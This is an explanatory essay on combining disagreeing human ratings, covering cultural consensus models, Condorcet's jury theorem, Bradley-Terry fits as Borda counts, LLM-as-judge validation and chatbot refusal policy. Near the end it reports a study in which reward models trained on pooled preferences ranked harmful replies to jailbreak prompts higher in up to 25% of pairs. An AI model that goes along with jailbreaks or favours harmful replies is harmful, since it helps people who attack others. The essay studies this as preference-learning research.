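Later versions of the theory allow several answer keys and infer who follows which. This differs from NUTMEG, which needs someone to supply the groups. Anders and colleagues apply the idea to ratings on a continuous scale. Each person belongs to one culture, forms an impression equal to that culture's answer plus some error, and then reports it in their own way, perhaps by avoiding the ends of the scale or favouring one side. The correlation between two people's ratings becomes a product of three terms:

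r(1, 2) = r(1, key of 1) × r(2, key of 2) × r(key of 1, key of 2)

If both people use the same key, the last term is 1 and the formula reduces to the original product rule. Ruth's and Sam's judgements had a correlation of 0.2 because each followed their own standard perfectly and the two standards had a correlation of 0.2.

When there are several cultures, the number of large factors usually matches the number of answer keys. Anders and colleagues warn that this fails when an extra culture is small or its key resembles the largest culture's. In their simulations, the model could recover cultures with as few as six members if there were 30 items.

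In one study, 66 people rated how important 30 habits were for good health, from 0% to 100%. The model found three cultures, with 39, 14 and 13 members. The largest put little weight on avoiding genetically modified food. The other two cared a lot about avoiding it, but one was against animal products and the other favoured them. Medical research could test some of these beliefs, but the model doesn't identify which culture is right about them.

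The factors at first suggested two cultures, the second either small or similar to the first. Anders and colleagues settled on three after simulating data from each fitted model and comparing the results with the real ratings, partly by eye. The cultures were hard to count because their answer keys were similar, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.68.

Another weakness is that the theory treats every question separately. An answer key for 30 health habits can't predict the answer for a 31st, and nobody can ask a whole crowd about every post on a forum. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) replaces the stored key with a formula. An existing neural network turns each item into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Each culture has its own weights, and its answer is the weighted sum of those numbers. The model can then use a culture's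 answers for known items to predict its answer for a new one. It also infers the number of cultures, up to a cap.

They applied it to 40 sets of ratings of jokes, leaders, foods, risks and computer-generated faces. It explained an average of 41% of the variance in ratings of items it hadn't seen, compared with 33% for a version with a single culture. The original theory, which cannot distinguish between new items, explained almost none. The new model also worked with sparse data. On ratings of people's effectiveness as leaders, it explained 17% of the variance after training on a tenth of the items and 35% after training on four fifths.

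The number of cultures is much less certain than these predictions. For the leadership ratings, Gürkan and Suchow's full model produced six or seven. When they stopped it from adjusting for how widely each person spread their answers over the scale, it produced one, and still explained 31% of the variance. Without differences in competence, it produced ten. The model also produced more than one culture in all 40 data sets, including ratings of the age and hair colour of faces, although for age nearly everyone belonged to the same one. Some of these "cultures" may therefore be habits of using a rating scale. They also acknowledge that giving each person a single culture is a simplification, since people may follow different norms in different settings.

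### A personal answer for each rater

The most flexible alternative gives every rater a true answer of their own. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, which splits this answer into a shared part μⱼ and a stable personal deviation δᵢⱼ, adds three influences on the rating that person i gives to item j on occasion t:

rating = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

βⱼ is the item's ambiguity, ρᵢ is the rater's general tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise. Suppose two raters both consider a sarcastic "Whatever you say, boss" offensive, but one tends to miss sarcasm and marks it as fine. That rater has made a mistake by their own standard, and the model assigns the mistake to ρ rather than δ.

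To find such mistakes, researchers need to know which answers raters would stand by. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses VariErr, a data set of 500 sentence pairs. Four raters judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same raters saw all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each made sense. A rater who rejected their earlier label and explanation had made an error by their own standard.

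The researchers then looked at who accepted whose work. If the task has one shared truth, they reasoned, most of the variation in acceptance should come from the items, because some are hard for everybody. If truths are personal, most of it should come from the raters and from particular pairs of raters who understand each other. They estimated these variances (on the log-odds scale):

| Source of variation | Variance |
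|---|---|
| Person judging the explanation | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Person who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

They conclude that VariErr is closer to the personal-truth case, but the figures are more mixed. Their formal criterion for personal truth requires the variances for writers and for pairings to be much larger than the variance for items, and both are smaller. The largest figure shows that some judges were stricter than others, which could happen even if all four agreed about what follows from what. The pairings also include raters judging their own work. If people recognise their own reasoning and judge it more leniently, that alone would produce some of the 0.23.

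Four raters are also too few to estimate how much raters vary in strictness. Even if we knew each rater's strictness exactly, a variance of 1.16 among the four would be compatible with a true variance from about 0.4 to 16.

The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but the odds that raters rejected their own labels were 0.68 times as high. The researchers suggest that people found their own reading of an ambiguous item coherent even when others disagreed. This is plausible, but they counted an item as ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it. A lone dissenter's label therefore makes an item ambiguous if the dissenter stands by it, but not if everyone rejects it, including the dissenter. Part of both results follows from this definition.

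VariErr also provides little information about momentary noise. The model of errors against the consensus has two "trials" for each rating, but these are two ways of scoring the same label and explanation, not two attempts by the rater.

The researchers caution that structured disagreement doesn't prove that several answers are valid. Two raters may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences, or because they trained on the same examples. Two experts may also agree with each other and disagree with two novices.

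Even with these reservations, the results don't look like those for a task with one truth and random mistakes. Raters can disagree consistently even about whether one sentence follows from another, which seems to be a factual question. Someone who takes "some students passed" to mean that others failed will label many pairs differently from someone who doesn't, and will stand by those labels. On this measure, class labels and value judgements differ by degree, since both can vary partly because some items are hard and partly because of lasting differences between raters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* applied the measure to only one task, so it can't show how much more of the variation would come from differences between raters on a question about values.

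### How much a single rating can support

These models become harder to fit as the number of hidden answers grows. Suppose ten raters each give a yes-or-no rating to each of 100 posts, for 1,000 ratings in all.

| Hidden quantity | Hidden answers to estimate |
|---|---|
| One true label per post | 100 labels |
| A distribution per post | 100 shares |
| A key for each of two cultures | 200 labels and 10 memberships |
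| A personal answer per rater and post | 1,000 labels |

The last row has as many hidden answers as ratings. A modeller can fit any data perfectly by setting each personal answer equal to the rating that person gave. Every rater is then 100% accurate, including one who clicked at random, and the model predicts nothing about the next ratings.

A model can still recover some personal deviation if it follows a pattern. If Ruth has accepted 20 posts that quote a slur to report abuse, and Sam has rejected all of them, a model can learn this difference and predict their answers to the next such post. According to Xu and Jurgens, some models give each rater a separate output on top of a shared representation of the text. Others describe each rater with an embedding, which works better for thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few items. But if Ruth gives one answer that fits no pattern,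 that rating alone can't show whether it reflects her view or a mistake.

Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use partial pooling, which estimates each rater partly from their own answers and partly from everyone else's. For example, on the most evenly split pair in the kidney study, stable differences between people accounted for about 61% of the variance in answers. If a new participant chooses patient A once, the best guess is therefore that they would choose A again about 80% of the time, rather than always. After four choices of A in a row, the estimate rises to about 93%.

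These estimates depend on the repeated questions used to calculate the 61%. If everyone had answered each question only once, the chance that this participant would choose A again could have been anything from 50% to 100%.

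## What an average of value judgements means

A model may correctly predict that one participant in the kidney study would choose patient A and another would choose patient B, but the hospital has only one kidney, so somebody has to combine their answers. People combine answers either to estimate an uncertain fact or to reach a compromise between people who want different things. The arithmetic can be the same in both cases, so it is easy to mistake a compromise for an estimate of a fact.

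### A jury and an opinion poll

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is good evidence. His result, now called the jury theorem, applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 it is right 98% of the time. In a group of 1,001, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

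In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. Independence between voters also matters, because if the evidence misleads most voters on one question in ten, no crowd, however large, will be right more than 90% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes research with different premises, some of which concludes that a fairly small group does best or that even huge groups make mistakes.

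Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines 100 voters, each right 60% of the time, who split 55 to 45. That split is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong. With 10,000 voters and the same 55% share, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 177 digits.

Suppose the same 10,000 people say whether they personally find a forum post acceptable, and 55% do. The standard error of that share is half a percentage point, compared with five points for 100 people. The extra 9,900 answers give a much more precise estimate of how many people find the post acceptable, but they provide no evidence that the 55% are right.

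The majority in a large vote can also reliably show which option suits more people. If option A suits 60% of a population, B suits the rest, and everyone recognises what suits them 80% of the time, A will get about 56% of the vote. But the answer depends on the population, and in another it could be B without anyone having made a mistake.

### When majorities run in a circle

With three or more options, the two purposes can lead to different readings of the same votes. Young retells an example from Condorcet in which 60 people compare three policies: hiring more police, lengthening prison sentences and training ex-convicts. They prefer more police to longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to training by 42 to 18, and training to more police by 35 to 25.

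If the question is which policy would reduce crime most per dollar, there is a correct ranking, and it can't be circular, so at least one majority must be wrong. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the closest vote is the most likely to be wrong, and dropping it leaves sentences first, training second and police third.

If people are saying which policy they consider most just, there may be no mistake to find. Sixty people with perfectly consistent rankings can produce exactly these totals, so the circle may accurately describe what the crowd wants. Dropping the closest vote still gives a usable ranking. It overrules as few of the 180 pairwise votes as any ranking can, which is a reason to call it a fair compromise. Young notes that looking for a correct answer and looking for a compromise can lead to the same method under suitable conditions, so the method alone doesn't show which one somebody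 has found.

In another of Condorcet's examples, 81 voters rank three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Condorcet thought Peter should win because he beats each of the others. His colleague Borda had proposed giving a candidate one point each time a voter ranks them above another candidate. Under that rule, Paul wins with 109 points, ahead of Peter with 101 and Jack with 33.

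Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option, even when all voters are trying to identify the same truth. If each comparison in this example is an independent judgement, Peter is more likely to be the best candidate when the judgements are right 60% of the time, but Paul is when they are right only 51% of the time. Evidence about the voters' accuracy could therefore settle which rule to use. On a question of values there may be no accuracy to measure, and somebody has to decide whether a one-vote win over Paul should count for more than Paul's stronger support against Jack.

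### What a Bradley-Terry fit computes

A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons has also chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes this point about all the usual ways of training an AI system on preferences.

Suppose Peter, Paul and Jack are three chatbot replies, and the 81 raters compare every pair. One score per reply can reproduce the votes exactly only if the odds of choosing Peter over Jack equal the odds of Peter over Paul times the odds of Paul over Jack. Here the product is (41/40) × (69/12) = 5.9, but the odds of Peter over Jack are 60/21 = 2.9, so no set of scores can fit the votes exactly.

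Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit finds the choice frequencies closest to the raters' actual frequencies, among all those that a single score per reply could produce. They call this a projection. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compared it.

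In the example, the fitted scores are 1.44 for Paul, 1.29 for Peter and 0 for Jack:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Peter over Paul | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| Peter over Jack | 74.1% | 78.4% |
| Paul over Jack | 85.2% | 80.8% |

The model is a few points out on every pair, and it predicts that most raters prefer Paul to Peter when most prefer Peter.

The fitted scores put the replies in the same order as Borda's points. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens when raters compare randomly chosen pairs, whatever hidden context affects their choices. They define an option's Borda count as its average chance of being preferred to the other options. Each rater in effect scores a reply by its position in their own ranking, and the Borda count averages those positions.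 A rater who is appalled by a reply and one who finds it slightly worse than the rest both rank it last, so they lower its score by the same amount.

The result also depends on which other replies are in the comparison. If the developer removes Jack and asks only about the other two, Peter gets the higher score. Condorcet complained that Borda's method relies on "irrelevant factors", because votes about Jack affect the order of Peter and Paul. An election has a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that a chatbot, by contrast, has a vast range of possible replies, and that the model generating them changes while raters are still giving feedback. The scores therefore partly reflect which replies the raters saw.

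Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, 30 raters rank Peter first, Paul second and Jack last. If nine of them pretend to prefer Jack to Paul, Paul falls to 100 points and Peter wins with 101. Raters who all want to identify the same correct answer have less reason to misreport.

### Sixty people by 3 and forty people by 10

Average utility can favour one reply while the fitted scores favour the other, as in the earlier example of a 70% majority with mild preferences. The conflict can be much sharper. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A by 3 units and 40% prefer reply B by 10. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose A with probability

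0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.57

The fitted score gap is ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.29 in favour of A. The average utility gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, which favours B. With only two replies, one score gap can always reproduce the vote exactly, so checking the fit would reveal nothing wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with more at stake. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

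Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted scores rank replies in the same order as average utility if raters' utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every reply, and if that variation has a fairly ordinary shape. These conditions might roughly hold for small differences in taste. They fail for the Pell Grant information because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about, say, a paragraph on essay deadlines.

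The figure of −2.2 depends on the assumption that a unit means the same for both groups. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap measures how consistently someone chooses. The first group's gap of 3 in favour of A means choosing A about 95% of the time, and the second group's gap of 10 in favour of B means choosing A about once in 22,000 times. But a copy editor might choose the reply with correct apostrophes that consistently and have very little at stake. If the second group's 10 units matter only as much as 2 of the first group's, the average becomes 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and A wins, as it does whenever those 10 units matter less than 4.5 of the first group's.

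Economists have long argued about whether utilities can be compared between people. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of basic conditions. Echenique and colleagues cite d'Aspremont and Gevers, who showed in 1977 that averaging becomes possible if we can make such comparisons. Echenique and colleagues' response-time method puts everybody's preferences on a common scale, but a developer still has to assume that someone who decides twice as easily cares more.

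Evidence from outside the ratings may make it easier to defend a comparison of how much an answer matters to different people. In the Pell Grant case, we can compare the college money one student could lose with the few seconds another spends reading an irrelevant paragraph. It is much harder to compare one person's offence at a joke about religion with another's amusement. A rule that gives great weight to intense preferences would also reward raters who exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

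### Choosing an AI judge by the majority label

Once a requester has reduced the answers to one label per item, that label may become the standard for judging other answers. For example, developers often use a language model as a "judge" to rate the outputs of other AI systems. To choose the judge, they usually collect several human ratings of each output, combine them into a single "gold label", and pick the model that agrees with the gold labels most often.

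Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested this procedure on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The usual form makes raters pick one answer even if they think two are reasonable, and people and models may break such ties differently. In the researchers' alternative, raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Judges chosen by the usual procedure performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with these fuller answers.

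The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave a figure of 34% and examined one case in detail. It compared five models on Civil Comments, a data set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and measured how often each model agreed with the human raters on whether to filter a comment. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would consider "toxic" a reasonable answer.

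The data set records only one answer per rater, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual procedure picked the best judge. When they assumed 30%, it picked a judge that matched the human decision on 55% of comments, about a third fewer than the 84% matched by another model.

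Much of this change comes from a stricter filter. If nobody who chose another answer would also accept "toxic", about half of the raters have to choose it before a comment counts as toxic. If 30% of the others would accept it, about 29% is enough, because 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The best judge for one filter can be a poor judge for the other. The researchers call the cutoff of one half a policy decision, and the team that built the data set could have chosen a different one. Agreement with the majority label can't show which filter a platform should use.

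### Three judges and one burglary

Disagreement can be a fault even if nobody can verify the right answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, argues this in *Noise* (2021), mainly about professionals who make decisions on behalf of an organisation. Suppose three judges in the same court would give two, four and six years in prison for the same burglary by someone with the same record. A rota decides which judge hears the case.

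The defendant could spend four extra years in prison because of which judge was on the rota, which has nothing to do with the burglary. We can object to this without knowing the right sentence. The judges are supposed to be interchangeable, since each applies the same law for the same court, and few people would accept a rule that openly set sentences by drawing lots. An average or a guideline would treat like cases alike. People could also read a guideline, criticise it and vote to change it, which is harder with three judges' private standards.

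Even a moral realist who has no idea what the right sentence is has a reason to average the judges' sentences. If there is a right sentence and we measure mistakes by their squares, the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance between judges. The variance here is 2.67, so giving everyone the average sentence of four years reduces the average squared error by 2.67 whatever the right sentence is. It falls from 3.67 to 1 if the right sentence is five years, and from 11.67 to 9 if it is one year.

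This argument depends on how we measure mistakes. If we use absolute errors instead of squared errors, averaging makes no difference when the right sentence is one year, since the average error is three years either way. If the right sentence is two years, averaging means that no defendant receives it, whereas a third did under the old system. Averaging also preserves any prejudice that the judges share. And if one judge heard evidence of a threat that the other two didn't know about, their sentences differ for a reason that the court should take into account.

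Even where the argument works, it supports giving like cases the same sentence. It doesn't show that the sentence should be four years, because a guideline of three or five years would remove exactly as much variation.

Raters may not be interchangeable in the way that judges are. The argument about judges covers raters hired to apply a platform's written rule, but not users asked what they personally find acceptable. The platform may still need a single rule for those users, but it shouldn't record disagreement with that rule as error.

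### One refusal policy

An AI company faces a similar problem when it decides which requests its chatbot should refuse. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and 60% of raters would answer and the rest would refuse. A chatbot that copied this split by answering 60% of the time would treat identical users differently. It would also fail as a safeguard, because a burglar who asked three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer. The company needs a consistent policy for this request, even if its raters never agree.

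Averaging the replies might be worse than choosing one, because a vague half-answer could be useless to someone locked out of their own home and still help a burglar a little. The court's average of four years was at least a sentence that one of the judges would have given.

A chatbot can also vary its replies in ways that a court can't. Users who like blunt feedback can have it without affecting anyone who prefers gentle feedback, so the company may not need one policy on bluntness for everyone. The case for one policy is stronger when someone other than the user bears the risk, as the owner of the lock does.

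The company then has to choose a rule for combining the ratings, and an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. Half of the comparisons in their data set were about which reply was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful, with no labels to distinguish the two kinds. They tested trained models on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on all the comparisons ranked the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness.

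Their alternative estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. In one version, the model preferred the harmful reply in 32% of pairs. When the researchers judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range (the first percentile), the figure fell to 13%. The model's accuracy at recognising helpful replies to ordinary requests was 66% under both rules. The ratings were the same each time, so the difference came from how cautiously the researchers chose to combine them.

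That cautious rule is easy to defend for jailbreaks but may be harder to defend for jokes about religion, where a small group's strong objection could block a reply that most people enjoy. A company can defend its policy as a decision without claiming to have discovered that the policy is morally correct.

Other people can assess that decision only if the company reports how it decided. In the lock example, it could say that its chatbot answers the question, that 60% of 2,000 users favoured answering and 40% favoured refusing, and that it followed the majority. It should also say how it recruited those users and what it asked them. A group representing burglary victims could then object that chatbot users were the wrong people to ask, or that a simple majority gives too little weight to the people whose homes are at risk.
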